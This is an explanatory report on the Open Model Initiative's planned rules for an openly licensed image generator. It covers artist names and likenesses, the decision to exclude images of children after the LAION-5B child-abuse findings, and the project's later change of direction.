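# The Open Model Initiative's rules for training data and content in its planned image model

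## The initiative, its planned model and what it has released

The Open Model Initiative (OMI) is a project to build an openly licensed image generator, a program that turns a written description into a picture. Invoke, Comfy Org and Civitai launched it in June 2024. Invoke sells image-generation software to professional studios, Comfy Org develops ComfyUI, an interface for running image models, and Civitai runs a website where people share models they have modified. A day after the launch, OMI said its model should be unable to respond to artists' names or reproduce people's likenesses without their consent, and that its training data would leave out images of children. By June 2026 OMI had not released the model.

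### How an image generator learns

An image generator of this kind learns from pictures paired with captions, the text that accompanies them. Developers usually gather enormous numbers of these pairs from the web. OpenAI's CLIP model learned which words go with which visual features by comparing about 400 million pairs, according to *Situating the social issues of image generation models* (2023). Its training makes the numerical codes for a picture and its own caption more similar, and the codes for mismatched pictures and captions less similar. A generator can then use CLIP's text encoder to turn a user's prompt into numbers.

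Stability AI, the company behind the Stable Diffusion models, describes the rest of the procedure in its technical notes on version 2.1. One network compresses each training image by a factor of eight along each side, which reduces a 512-by-512-pixel image from about 786,000 numbers to about 16,000. The training program adds random noise to the compressed image, and a second network learns to predict that noise from the noisy image and the encoded caption. To make a new picture, the second network starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the user's prompt. The first network then expands the result to full size.

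A model's abilities depend on its training data, not on any rule about content in this procedure. It draws hands well if its training data included plenty of hands, and it responds to a name if captions tied that name to a recognisable look. Developers who want a model to lack some ability can therefore remove chosen images or captions before training, which is called data filtering, or rewrite the captions. The text encoder makes this harder because it often comes from another organisation and brings associations from data that the developer didn't choose.

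The first, large training run produces a base model, a general model for others to adapt. Fine-tuning is further training of that model on a smaller set of images, to add or strengthen an ability such as drawing in a particular style. It costs far less than the first run, and hobbyists do it on their own computers. They can do this with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, run and modify. An open-weight model does not always come with its training data. *i1* (2026), a study of how to train text-to-image models, distinguishes models with only open weights from those whose developers also published the data and training code. OMI's plans pointed towards the second kind.

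Emad Mostaque, who founded Stability AI, compared Stable Diffusion to a pizza base to which users add their own toppings, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. He also believed that adding content to a trained model is much easier than removing it. OMI later divided responsibility in a similar way, between the base model and whatever people added to it.

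### Two releases that made users wary of "safety"

Mostaque was defending Stable Diffusion 2.0, which Stability AI released in November 2022, about three months after the original. Its training images came from LAION-5B, a public list of links to more than five billion captioned web images. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, the company used an automatic filter to remove adult content, which users call NSFW ("not safe for work"). It also replaced the text encoder, OpenAI's CLIP, with OpenCLIP, which the organisation LAION had developed.

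Users noticed both changes. Prompts ending "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", a game artist who had publicly objected to such imitation, stopped producing the expected look, and some users suspected that Stability AI had deleted artists from the data. Mostaque denied this, saying that OpenAI's undisclosed data had included "loads of celebrities and artists" while LAION's had not, so the new encoder had not learned the names. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology*, still thought it reasonable to assume that the company wanted to avoid lawsuits. If Mostaque was right about the cause, the model lost much of its response to artist names even though nobody had removed the artists' pictures from the data.

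Mostaque justified the NSFW filter by saying that an open model could not safely contain both children and NSFW content. The Decoder quoted him as saying that a developer had to "get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW". Stability AI dropped the NSFW images, and critics accused it of censorship. OMI later chose to exclude children instead.

Stability AI reported in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had also "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", which made people harder to generate. The company's technical notes give a cut-off of 0.1 on the detector's score for how likely an image is to be unsafe, and call it conservative. A cut-off that low also removes many harmless pictures. For version 2.1, the company loosened the filter and announced better anatomy and hands, but it also added data and trained the model further,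 so the comparison does not isolate the filter's effect. Even so, this is better evidence than most of what users later said about the filter's effects, because it comes from the people who could see the dataset.

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on 12 June 2024, which revived the argument. Reddit users posted many pictures of mangled hands and tangled bodies, and in one widely read thread a user asked why the model was so bad at "girls lying on the grass". Another comment on Reddit read, "At least our datasets are safe and ethical!" For the article *Ridiculed Stable Diffusion 3 release excels at AI generated body horror* (2024), Ars Technica tried the prompt "a man showing his hands" and got an image of a man holding up two giant hands, both backwards.

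Stability AI's *License Update* concedes "critical quality issues", mainly with body poses and with words that rarely appeared in the training set. When the company announced version 3.5 that October, it showed a picture of a woman lying on grass and admitted that the June model had fallen short of the company's standards, as PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Can Generate Pictures of Women Lying Down on Grass* (2024) reports.

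It is less certain that the NSFW filter caused the bad anatomy. Stability AI did use one, and its March 2024 research paper describes removing explicit images before training. Justin Maier, Civitai's chief executive, attributed the anatomy to "safety for Stability AI", meaning protection from liability. But 404 Media could not establish the cause in its article *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever*, and Stability AI did not answer its questions. An overly strict filter would leave too few images of certain poses in the training set, but such a shortage could have other causes. The critics also disagree about SDXL, Stability AI's July 2023 model. Maier said in December 2023 that filtering had made it worse at drawing bodies too, whereas the Ars Technica article counts it among the models that had recovered from the effects of filtering.

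The licence was at least as serious a problem for the companies that later founded OMI. Stability AI offered the weights for non-commercial use, with a "Creator" licence from $20 a month for small companies and a separate one for larger businesses, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium now available as open source* (2024). On 17 June Civitai temporarily banned all Stable Diffusion 3 models from its site, along with any model whose training set included Stable Diffusion 3 images. 404 Media reported that Maier feared a future owner of Stability AI's rights might force people to take their models down or pay heavy fees. Kent Keirsey, Invoke's chief executive, understood the licence to treat every fine-tuned version as a derivative work that its maker would not own.

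Stability AI backed down fairly quickly, but by then its critics had started their own project. The revised licence, which Stability AI (2024) last updated on 5 July, allowed free commercial use by anyone earning up to $1 million a year. The company also promised never to require people who followed its terms to delete their fine-tuned models.

### Launch, criteria and the June 2024 FAQ

Keirsey and Maier announced the Open Model Initiative on Reddit's Stable Diffusion forum on 25 June 2024, together with Comfy Org's pseudonymous founder, comfyanonymous, and Christoph Schuhmann of LAION. LAION withdrew within a day after users objected to its involvement. The founders complained that recent image and video models had come with restrictive licences and "compromised capabilities", and they set three criteria for the models they would support. Two of their three criteria were that a model be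 "true open source" and that it be capable enough to compete with proprietary products. To count as open source, it needed a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of the term.

It also had to be ethical, which the founders defined narrowly. A model met the criterion if its developers had dealt with the serious, well-founded complaints about "unconsented references", meaning references to artists and other people who had not agreed to them, while still "recognizing training activities as fair use". Fair use is the US copyright doctrine that permits some copying without permission. The founders thus accepted that artists had a grievance when users could reproduce their style by entering their names, but rejected the larger complaint that developers had trained on their work at all. Civitai (2024) published a slightly softer version on its own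 site on 26 June, which said "recognizing fair use" and did not mention training. 404 Media thought the criterion sounded much like the status quo on Civitai.

On the same day OMI answered questions in a second Reddit post, the June 2024 FAQ, which users also copied to the forum feddit.it. One question was what "ethical" really meant. The Open Model Initiative replied that it would not train three capabilities into the base model:

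- The model would not recognise an unconsented artist's name in a way that let a prompt single out that artist's body of work.
- It would not generate the likeness of unconsented individuals.
- It would not produce AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

To prevent AI-generated CSAM, OMI planned to assemble datasets without any depictions of children, though only "as a general rule". OMI wrote in the FAQ, "It is not our intent to make the model incapable of NSFW material", and added that its definition of safety did not cover restricting such output. This was probably the most important assurance in the post for readers who remembered the releases of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 3.

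OMI expected some users to "chafe" at the exclusions, but argued that these capabilities do not belong in a base model meant to serve everyone. It said it would design the model for fine-tuning, so that people could choose to add more through training and take responsibility for doing so. It also promised to look into tools for describing a style without an artist's name.

The rest of the FAQ covered how a group of small companies might build such a model. More than 100 people had volunteered, including the creator of PonyXL, a widely used fine-tuned model, and several suppliers of computing power had verbally offered support. Comfy Org leaned towards an improved version of Stable Diffusion 3's design. OMI had narrowed its choice of licence to MIT or Apache 2.0, both standard permissive software licences. The FAQ gave much less detail on the exclusions, and did not name a filter, explain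 how OMI would decide that an image showed a child, or describe how an artist might give consent.

### The Linux Foundation and the promised alpha

On 12 August 2024 the Linux Foundation (2024), the non-profit that hosts Linux and many other open-source projects, accepted OMI and announced that a community-led steering committee would govern it. The Foundation also promised irrevocable licences "without deletion clauses or recurring costs", a fairly direct response to the dispute over Stable Diffusion 3. OMI planned to build a transparent training dataset and begin captioning it. It would then complete a test model for red teaming, in which testers try to draw out harmful behaviour, and release an alpha version with fine-tuning scripts by the end of the year.

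Later in 2024 OMI joined LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's branch for AI projects, as a "Sandbox" project. LF AI & Data's welcome announcement repeated the three criteria, with Civitai's softer wording on fair use. Neither announcement mentioned children or specified what the model would be unable to do, so readers still had to consult the FAQ for those details.

### What exists

The alpha does not seem to have been released. Around January 2025, the Open Model Initiative (OMI) page on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models and data, showed recent activity on only two datasets and none on a model. In June 2026 the page listed one model and six datasets. The model, SVQVAE, dates from July 2025 and is not the kind of image generator OMI had promised.

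Bryant's *SVQVAE (Scalable Vector Quantized Variational Autoencoder)* describes an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, as the first network in Stable Diffusion does. In a vector-quantized autoencoder, the compressed image is made up of entries from a fixed "codebook", like a mosaic made from a limited set of tiles. Bryant's version handles large pictures in sections and can rebuild them at several sizes. The description doesn't mention it taking a written prompt. The network could serve as one component of a generator, but OMI would still need to train the part that connects words to pictures, which is where the rules on names apply.

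Its licence is OpenMDW, a permissive licence for AI models that the Linux Foundation and the PyTorch Foundation introduced in 2025, according to *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026). The FAQ's earlier shortlist was MIT and Apache 2.0.

Four of the six datasets date from August 2025 and are named "photography", "digital-art", "synthetic-images" and "hdr-or-raw" (the last refers to photographic file formats). A fifth, from October 2024, is named after Rapidata, a company that collects human judgements. The oldest, "initial-test-dataset", has about 120,000 entries, while CLIP was trained on some 3,000 times as many image-text pairs. The list does not show whether anyone screened the images for children or the captions for names.

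Lack of access to closed data need not have stopped the project. *i1* argues from experiments that developers can build a competitive text-to-image model starting from open data and a published procedure. Those experiments left out data filtering, however, so they don't show how much OMI's exclusions would have reduced quality.

OMI has also produced software for preparing data. Open Model Initiative's *graphcap* presents a captioning tool in alpha testing. The tool uses vision-language models (models that take in images and produce text) to describe each picture from several angles, such as formal art criticism, emotional tone or storytelling, and volunteers can spread the work over many computers. This tool matters to the rules on names because whoever writes the captions decides which words the model can learn. Open Model Initiative's *Data Pipeline* describes a companion project for managing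 captions and standardising metadata across large datasets. Its introduction covers goals and licences but has no content rules. In April 2026 the code's public page, Open Model Initiative's *OMI Data Pipeline*, still had the notice "No releases published".

The project has since changed direction. In an undated post that was online by 21 April 2026, Zhipeng Huang, who chairs OMI's new Technical Steering Committee, announced "Phase II". The members Huang lists come from Tencent, the Beijing institute BAAI, New York University, LMU Munich and several open-source software projects. The post does not mention Invoke, Comfy Org or Civitai. The main project in Phase II is an "ImageGen SpeedRun", a community effort to find faster ways of training image models, modelled on earlier speed contests for language models. Phase II also includes publishing reproducible training recipes and setting common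 evaluation standards. The stated aims do not include a finished base model for artists and hobbyists.

Huang's post does not repeat the content rules either. It mentions "ethical data curation practices" among the concerns of the first phase, but not artists, likenesses or children. OMI appears never to have published a detailed data policy or a filter to implement the rules in the June 2024 FAQ, though it has not publicly withdrawn them. The new committee reviews proposals on data practices, so its members would presumably decide whether to keep the rules, which few of them seem to have helped write.

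## Artist names and the likenesses of real people

### What the two rules cover

Under OMI's June 2024 FAQ, the body of work of an artist who has not consented must not be "singularly referenceable in prompts". A user who types the artist's name should not get pictures that look like that artist's in particular. The wording does not require OMI to leave the artworks out of the training data. It also allows the model to produce images in a similar style when a user describes the style without naming the artist.

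The rule on likenesses is broader than the one on artist names. The model should not generate the likeness of any individual who has not consented, even if the prompt contains no name, and "individuals" covers private people as well as film stars. OMI did not mention the dead. Read literally, the rules would exclude Rembrandt's name and Abraham Lincoln's face, since neither man can consent. OMI probably didn't intend that, but the volunteers who prepared the data would have had to guess whether the rules covered dead people.

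The criterion behind these rules was published in two versions. The launch post on Reddit applied the term "fair use" to "training activities", but the shorter version from Civitai did not. By August 2024 Invoke's website also used the shorter wording, according to FOSS Force's *Linux Foundation Announces ‘Open Model Initiative’ to Promote Openly Licensed AI Models* (2024). The Reddit version treats training on copyrighted pictures without permission as lawful, which is legally disputed. The shorter version commits OMI to very little, since nobody in that dispute denies that fair use exists.

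As of late 2026, US law has not settled whether training AI models on copyrighted work without permission is legal. In June 2025, two federal trial judges in California ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* that training language models on books was fair use on the facts before them. The judge in the Meta case added that such training would be unlawful in many circumstances and that the plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments. Both cases concerned text, and neither ruling binds other courts. If a court decided that training an image model on copyrighted pictures was not fair use, OMI's rule on names would not be a defence, because it leaves the pictures in the data. But US copyright does not protect a general style, so the rule offered artists some protection that the law probably would not.

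### How a name becomes tied to a style or a face

Suppose a training set includes a painting by an invented artist, Orla Venn, captioned "Harbour at dusk, oil painting by Orla Venn". As the network learns to predict the noise added to this painting, the word "harbour" helps because many other pictures captioned with it show boats and water. The artist's name helps only if the pictures captioned with it share a visual feature, such as thick orange brushstrokes.

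If the training data includes only one painting captioned with an artist's name, the name has almost no influence on the images the network generates. After several hundred of Orla Venn's paintings, the network learns to associate her name with orange brushstrokes because this improves its predictions, and a user can then type "a bicycle by Orla Venn" and get a bicycle in her style. The network learns faces in the same way. An actor's clothes and surroundings change from one photograph to the next but the face stays the same, so the network learns to associate the actor's name with the face.

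*How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) estimated how many training images a model needs before it can imitate an artist's style or a person's face. The researchers prompted three older Stable Diffusion models with the names of artists, celebrities and politicians, generated 1,000 pictures for each name, and compared them with the training images of the same person or style. The resemblance rose sharply once the training data held between 200 and 600 images, depending on the model and on whether the name belonged to a face or a style. Training new models on different numbers of images would have been a better test, but very expensive. Because the researchers didn't do this, their estimate assumes that a model learns one artist's style, or one person's face, about as easily as another's.

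If the estimate is roughly right, a base model will rarely know a private person by name, because few private people have hundreds of captioned photographs online. The rule on likenesses would then affect public figures most, and fine-tuning would be a greater risk to private people than the base model itself.

Putting an artist's name in a prompt can strongly affect the image. A Reddit user called newsletternew tested SDXL 0.9, a preview of Stability AI's 2023 model, with the words "art by" followed by each of 3,887 artists' names, and reported that only a few had no significant effect. Another user in the thread noticed that many of the names produced much the same portrait of a woman facing left, and took this as a sign that the model barely knew those artists. A third found that a living artist's name sometimes produced a portrait of someone who looked vaguely like the artist, so a single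 name can raise the problems behind both of OMI's rules.

### Removing images, rewriting captions and asking for consent

OMI did not explain how it would break these links. The most drastic method is to remove the images. Without Venn's harbour painting, the model cannot learn her brushwork from it, but it also cannot learn from it about boats and evening light. OMI would have to find her other paintings too, including any whose captions do not name her, and work by her imitators would remain. Searching captions for names is also unreliable. Verma and colleagues found that only about 60% of the images whose captions mentioned a person or style actually showed it.

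In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of removing nearly all art from a model's training data. They started with a collection of photographs and discarded images whose captions contained art-related words, then images that CLIP scored as similar to art-related terms. In samples of 10,000 images inspected by hand, the number containing art fell from 315 before filtering to about 70 afterwards. They trained an image generator from scratch on the remaining 9 million image-caption pairs. They replaced the CLIP text encoder with BERT, a language model trained only on text, so it had no visual knowledge of any style.

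They then fine-tuned the generator on between 9 and 50 paintings by each of 17 artists, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original parameters unchanged. In a user study, 76.2% of participants thought the result matched the artist's style better than pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from the artist's name. Previous exposure to art still helped, since participants chose the photograph-trained model only 31.5% of the time when the comparison was a more elaborate style-copying method that used Stable Diffusion 1.4. Ren and colleagues conclude that artists could opt in to such a system, but that restricting the training data may not be enough to protect a style. Removal would therefore delay someone who wanted to copy Venn only until they had collected a few dozen of her paintings.

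Caption rewriting keeps the painting and changes its caption to something like "Oil painting of fishing boats in a harbour at dusk, with thick orange brushstrokes". The model still learns from Venn's work but doesn't learn to associate her name with it. A user could come close to her style by describing it, especially if few other painters work that way. This method fits the FAQ's wording best, and it would have suited graphcap, OMI's captioning tool.

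Removing names from captions can fail in at least two ways. A captioning model may recognise a famous painting or face and put the name back, so someone has to check the new captions as well. A ready-made text encoder may also have already learned to associate an artist's name with a style, as the change of encoder in Stable Diffusion 2.0 suggested. A Carnegie Mellon master's thesis, *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (2025), introduces a test of whether software can tell, from a picture alone, which of 110 artists the prompt named. A similar test could check OMI's model for leaks. If software did no better than chance on the model's images, the artists' names would presumably no longer be affecting them.

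Caption rewriting works less well for faces. If a caption reads "Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones" and OMI deletes only the actor's name, the model can still associate the character's name with his face. Even if OMI removes every name from the captions, the model learns what faces look like from a vast number of photographs and may sometimes produce one that closely resembles a real person. Users would have no reliable way to request that person, which is most of what the rule could achieve in practice. But OMI promised a model that would not generate likenesses of people without their consent, and no method of captioning can guarantee that.

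Under a consent system, OMI would keep "by Orla Venn" in the caption if Venn agreed, but it would still have to remove or recaption the work of everyone who had not agreed. It would also have to verify that the person consenting was really Venn, and decide what to do if she changed her mind after thousands of people had downloaded the model. Even with her consent, the model might not learn to imitate her style when prompted with her name. If she had only 40 paintings, she would be well below the threshold that Verma and colleagues estimated, and fine-tuning would serve her better.

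A company that runs its own image generator can block artists' names more easily than OMI can. DeviantArt, an online art community, offered artists who passed a manual review the option to make their usernames and pseudonyms unavailable in prompts, according to DeviantArt's *Create AI-Generated Art Fairly with DreamUp*. DeviantArt could do this with a filter on its website and update the list of blocked names whenever an artist applied. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can delete such a filter, so OMI had to make its exclusions during training.

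### What happened when Pony Diffusion dropped artists' names

OMI participant AstraliteHeart, the pseudonymous creator of the PonyXL models, had already tried caption rewriting on a large scale. AstraliteHeart trained Pony Diffusion V6 on about 2.6 million images of cartoon, anime, animal and pony characters. According to the model's official page, PurpleSmartAI's *Pony Diffusion V6*, the developers removed artists' names and filtered the images through a programme that let artists opt in or out. About half of the images had detailed captions, and all had descriptive tags.

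In *Towards Pony Diffusion V7*, an article from before OMI's launch, AstraliteHeart wrote that the model was meant "to foster creativity, not to replicate the styles of others". AstraliteHeart acknowledged that a model without artist tags is at "a considerable disadvantage", because the tags improve a picture's quality and help users get consistent results. Style descriptions in prompts "worked adequately but had limitations", and more advanced tools for controlling style had been disappointing.

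Users supplied the missing styles themselves with LoRAs. AstraliteHeart cited an "exceptionally popular" collection of style LoRAs as proof that people wanted more control. In March 2024, the My Little Pony fan site Equestria Daily reported in *The AI Warnings Continue* (2024) that people were using LoRAs to copy pony artists directly. The site said that this had always been possible but had "only really exploded" with the new Pony Diffusion. The model's popularity may explain much of that growth, because people make add-ons for models that many others use, but leaving out artists' names clearly did not stop the copying.

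Pony Diffusion is only a partial test of OMI's plan, because AstraliteHeart made V6 by fine-tuning SDXL, which had already learned thousands of artists' names. OMI intended to control the captions from the start.

For the next version, AstraliteHeart planned style tags similar to the nameless style tools that OMI later promised to explore. The training process would start with pictures grouped by artist, then regroup them based on people's judgments of whether pairs of images shared a style. Each group would get a neutral tag, such as "anime_1" or "sketch_42", so users could reliably request a style without naming anyone. But if one artist's pictures dominated a group, its tag would work much like that artist's name, and users would soon publish lists matching tags to artists. OMI's rule refers only to names, so it would not clearly forbid such a tag.

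### Censorship, lost range and the cost of consent

Many users disliked the rules from the beginning. Diffusion Digest's *Open Model Initiative Takes Shape* (2024), a newsletter issue from the week of the launch, reported that some people online feared an emphasis on "safety" and "ethics" would produce a heavily censored model and limit artistic expression. Others argued that requiring permission to learn from public data would make open models "nonviable".

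The worry about artistic range is the more persuasive one. About a year before OMI existed, newsletternew argued that AI art looked generic because people kept reusing the same few names, and that using the thousands of others in SDXL could fix this. Users could also combine names, which made the possibilities practically endless. AstraliteHeart's account supports the view that descriptions are a weaker substitute for names. In newsletternew's thread, however, a user called okamiueru asked readers to imagine spending a lifetime on a distinctive style, only for "your name, your style" to become "a keyword for a program to replicate it". OMI's rule addresses that complaint, but it can't do so without taking away a tool that users valued.

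Critics who called the policy unviable confused consent to use a name with consent to train on a picture. Under the policy it had announced, OMI needed consent only to use names and likenesses, and it could have met the rule on names by editing captions, without discarding any paintings.

The stricter policy has serious opponents. In a general discussion of AI training on the forum network Lemmy, a user named Even Adder argued that payment or permission requirements would "hand corporations a monopoly", because large companies already own huge collections and can afford to buy more. The cost argument is plausible, but some evidence suggests that developers can manage without individual permissions. The Public Domain 12M dataset contains 12.4 million captioned public-domain images, enough to train a base model according to Belshaw's *A large public domain image-text dataset to train frontier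 LLM models*.

Ren and colleagues also tested CommonCanvas, a model trained on about 30 million images whose creators had released them under Creative Commons licences. On a standard set of everyday photographs, it scored better than Stable Diffusion 1.4 on image quality (8.23 against 12.54, where lower is better) and matched the prompts equally well. However, Stable Diffusion 1.4 dates from 2022, and OMI wanted to compete with the proprietary models of 2024. The test also used photographs, so it is weak evidence of how well a model can produce images in the style of paintings.

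### Who answers for what users add

OMI replied to its critics that a base model should serve everyone and that fine-tuners should be responsible for whatever they added. This division of responsibility makes sense because if a base model can imitate thousands of artists, anyone can copy any of their styles by typing a name. Fine-tuning requires somebody to choose a particular artist, collect the pictures and train on them, and an artist who objects has some chance of finding that person. These steps are only a small obstacle, however, since Ren and colleagues needed no more than 50 paintings per artist.

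It is also unclear how responsibility would work in practice. For *Policy or Community?* (2026), Kang, Lin and Hwang interviewed 19 people in the United States who fine-tune image models and share them online. The interviewees generally supported policies against explicit harms, but they had no clear way to verify that a model was safe and were unsure how responsibility was divided between them and the base model's developers. They often relied on their own judgement and audience feedback, and community norms influenced them more than formal policies did. Announcing that fine-tuners were responsible would probably have changed little unless the websites that host their models enforced it.

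OMI's reply does not address the objection of artists who oppose the training itself. Rewriting captions would leave Venn's painting in the dataset without her permission or payment, and would make her contribution harder to see. DeviantArt promised to require users to credit an artist whose style they had referenced in a prompt, but nobody can give that credit if the prompt contains only "thick orange brushstrokes". One person asked Even Adder whether taking artists' work without consent or compensation went against the spirit of open source. Even Adder answered that training a model amounts to observation and analysis, which nobody should need permission to do. OMI's founders took much the same view in their launch post.

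### Civitai's ban on real people

Civitai, one of OMI's founders and a major host of fine-tuned models, later adopted a stricter rule for its website than OMI had proposed for the base model. On 22 May 2025 it announced that it would remove every model and image depicting a real person, according to an online copy of Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025). The ban covered both celebrities and private individuals, even in harmless pictures, and extended to fan art of film characters such as Harrison Ford's Indiana Jones.

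Civitai cited the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, a new US law against publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Neither law obviously required a website to delete an innocent portrait of an actor. Civitai tied the ban more specifically to payments, calling it "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and saying it had to finish the work that week. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* describes the ban as the latest of several policy changes that followed pressure from payment companies and the outlet's own reporting on nonconsensual pornography. Civitai acknowledged that it had often spoken of the value of content depicting real people, so it probably would not have banned all of it without this pressure.

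The new policy applied whether or not the person depicted had consented. Civitai said it was working with other companies on standards for verifying consent, which might allow some likeness models to return. To apply its own rules, OMI would have needed a similar way to verify consent.

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to researchers cited in 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Users had already organised to save copies, and they uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face under names such as "LORA" and "Test model". They also built a website where people could look up a deleted model and find the new copy. Most of the re-uploaded models depicted female celebrities.

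## The LAION-5B findings and the decision to leave out children

OMI's rule on children is stricter than its rules on names and likenesses. OMI planned to leave out all pictures of children, including harmless ones, rather than just edit their captions. Its only stated reason was to avoid the potential for AI-generated CSAM. Six months earlier, a Stanford researcher had reported finding real CSAM in LAION-5B, the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. LAION, the non-profit that compiled the dataset, was a member of OMI for about a day.

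### What the Stanford investigation found

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, David Thiel (2023) tried to measure how much real abuse images had contributed to training models such as Stable Diffusion. Thiel was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that studied harmful uses of technology. He told Hendrix (2023), in the interview *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that he started in about September 2023, after someone outside Stanford had noticed suspicious entries in LAION-5B and failed to get anyone to act.

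Most American researchers cannot legally view CSAM, even to identify it. Thiel's team therefore worked with hashes, short codes computed from images that can be used to identify them. Microsoft's PhotoDNA service compares these hashes with those of abuse images already known to child-protection organisations. The team sent PhotoDNA links that LAION's software had rated as probably unsafe, and the service fetched the images itself. Staff at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, who are allowed to view such material, then checked the matches and removed any false ones. The team also searched the dataset for entries similar to the confirmed ones and put those through the same checks. The Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* that its researchers did not view any abuse content.

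The team found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the search covered more than 32 million entries and that some of the confirmed images appeared more than once. LAION-5B has about 5.85 billion entries, so the confirmed images made up roughly one in 5.8 million.

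Thiel called the result a significant undercount. About 30% of the links his team checked no longer worked, but the images might still have been online when developers trained their models. Lists of known abuse images are also incomplete. He told Hendrix the true number might be two to five times what he had found, but described this as a gut feeling.

How these images affected the models is less clear. Thiel had previously assumed that a model produced CSAM by combining two concepts, "such as child and explicit act", according to a passage from the report quoted in TheBlaze's *Child sexual abuse material found in AI training dataset*. The new findings showed that some models had also trained on actual CSAM. But the report said the amount of CSAM did not necessarily mean it had "drastically" influenced the output beyond the model's ability to combine the two concepts. It probably had some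 influence, and repeated pictures of the same victims were a particular concern because they could reinforce those victims' likenesses.

The report advised developers to check images against lists of known CSAM and, ideally, to keep datasets scraped from the whole web for research and use better-curated ones for models they release to the public, IT World Canada reported. It also questioned whether developers should use even the most benign photographs of children without their families' consent, citing a US law on children's online privacy, according to O'Brien and Hadero (2023), in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*. Salvaggio (2024), in *LAION-5B, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the Original Sin of Generative AI*, summarised the team's position as a recommendation against training on images of children at all, especially for general-purpose models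 that mix many kinds of picture.

Thiel was less categorical in his interview with Hendrix. He said that anyone who kept using LAION's data would have to change it substantially, which could mean removing explicit material or removing images of children. OMI's plan was consistent with either version of his advice.

### LAION's response

LAION withdrew its datasets on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. In a statement that day, LAION (2023) stressed that it distributed only links, not images, and that it had filtered out illegal content before releasing the datasets. Thiel agreed that LAION had tried to do so, but thought its filters were poor. One relied on a model recognising "underaged", which he described as a legal concept that such a model does not really capture. He said LAION could have removed every known abuse image if it had consulted a child-safety organisation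 while assembling the dataset.

LAION learned of the findings from Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. LAION argued that an earlier warning would have let it act sooner. That is a fair criticism, but LAION had received warnings before. 404 Media found a 2021 message in which LAION's lead engineer wrote about illegal images that "there's no guarantee all of them are out". In August 2022 someone reported a disturbing caption in the dataset, and a LAION engineer took seven months to reply.

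The cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, came out on 30 August 2024 with about 5.5 billion pairs of links and captions. LAION (2024) reported removing 2,236 links to suspected CSAM, including the 1,008 from Thiel's report. The Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation had supplied more than 16 million hashes of known material, which let LAION find the links without opening them. LAION also removed links that matched a list of 399 from Human Rights Watch, which had been looking for pictures that might reveal private information about children.

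If LAION had deleted only the 2,236 links, anyone with the old list could have compared it with the new one and found exactly where the abuse images were. This problem had led Thiel to doubt whether anyone could clean the dataset safely. LAION avoided it by also deleting millions of other entries. The "research" version leaves out about 65 million entries that both a classifier and a keyword filter had marked as suspicious. The "research-safe" version leaves out about 176 million, including most NSFW images. LAION did not announce any filter for ordinary pictures of children in either version.

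LAION called 2,236 a strict upper bound on the number of links to CSAM known to its partners, and said the figure refuted claims that there were many thousands. The bound is roughly right, but it does not refute those claims. LAION looked for exact matches, which fail if someone has resized or re-saved a picture, and hash lists omit abuse images that nobody has reported. Thiel allowed for such gaps in his higher estimate, though he had little to base a number on.

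He nevertheless praised the clean-up, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". Cleaning the dataset could not change models that people had already trained. Runway ML, which had released Stable Diffusion 1.5, took the model down that same week, but many people already had copies on their own computers.

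### LAION's day in OMI

When OMI launched on 25 June 2024, LAION was its only member that specialised in training data, and LAION's best-known dataset was offline. OMI opened the next day's FAQ with a list of new participants, then announced that LAION was leaving. It said that "due to voiced community concern" it had talked to LAION and agreed to remove it from formal participation "at their request". Both sides can take credit for the decision under this wording, and it is unclear who raised the idea first.

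OMI did not say what the concern was. Kent Keirsey and the other founders do not appear to have publicly linked LAION's departure to the Stanford report, so the connection is an inference. It is plausible because the report was only six months old and LAION had not yet released its cleaned dataset. In the FAQ, OMI also follows the news of LAION's exit immediately with an assurance that it could "effectively curate the datasets" without LAION.

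But many artists also objected to LAION's collection of links to their work. 404 Media reported that LAION billed a German photographer $979 for what it called an unjustified copyright claim after he asked it to exclude his pictures. The coalition had just promised to deal with artists' complaints, so it might have found that record awkward too. Some users may simply have disliked the quality of LAION's data.

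Official accounts of OMI's founding soon omitted LAION. Civitai's edited announcement lists three initial members, and the Linux Foundation named the same three as founders that August. Diffusion Digest still listed LAION as a member on 30 June, four days after it left.

### Why OMI had to choose between children and NSFW content

Even if LAION had found and removed every abuse image, a model trained on the remaining pictures could still produce AI-generated CSAM, because image models combine things they have learned separately. The same ability would let a model generate a bicycle in Orla Venn's style even if she had never painted one.

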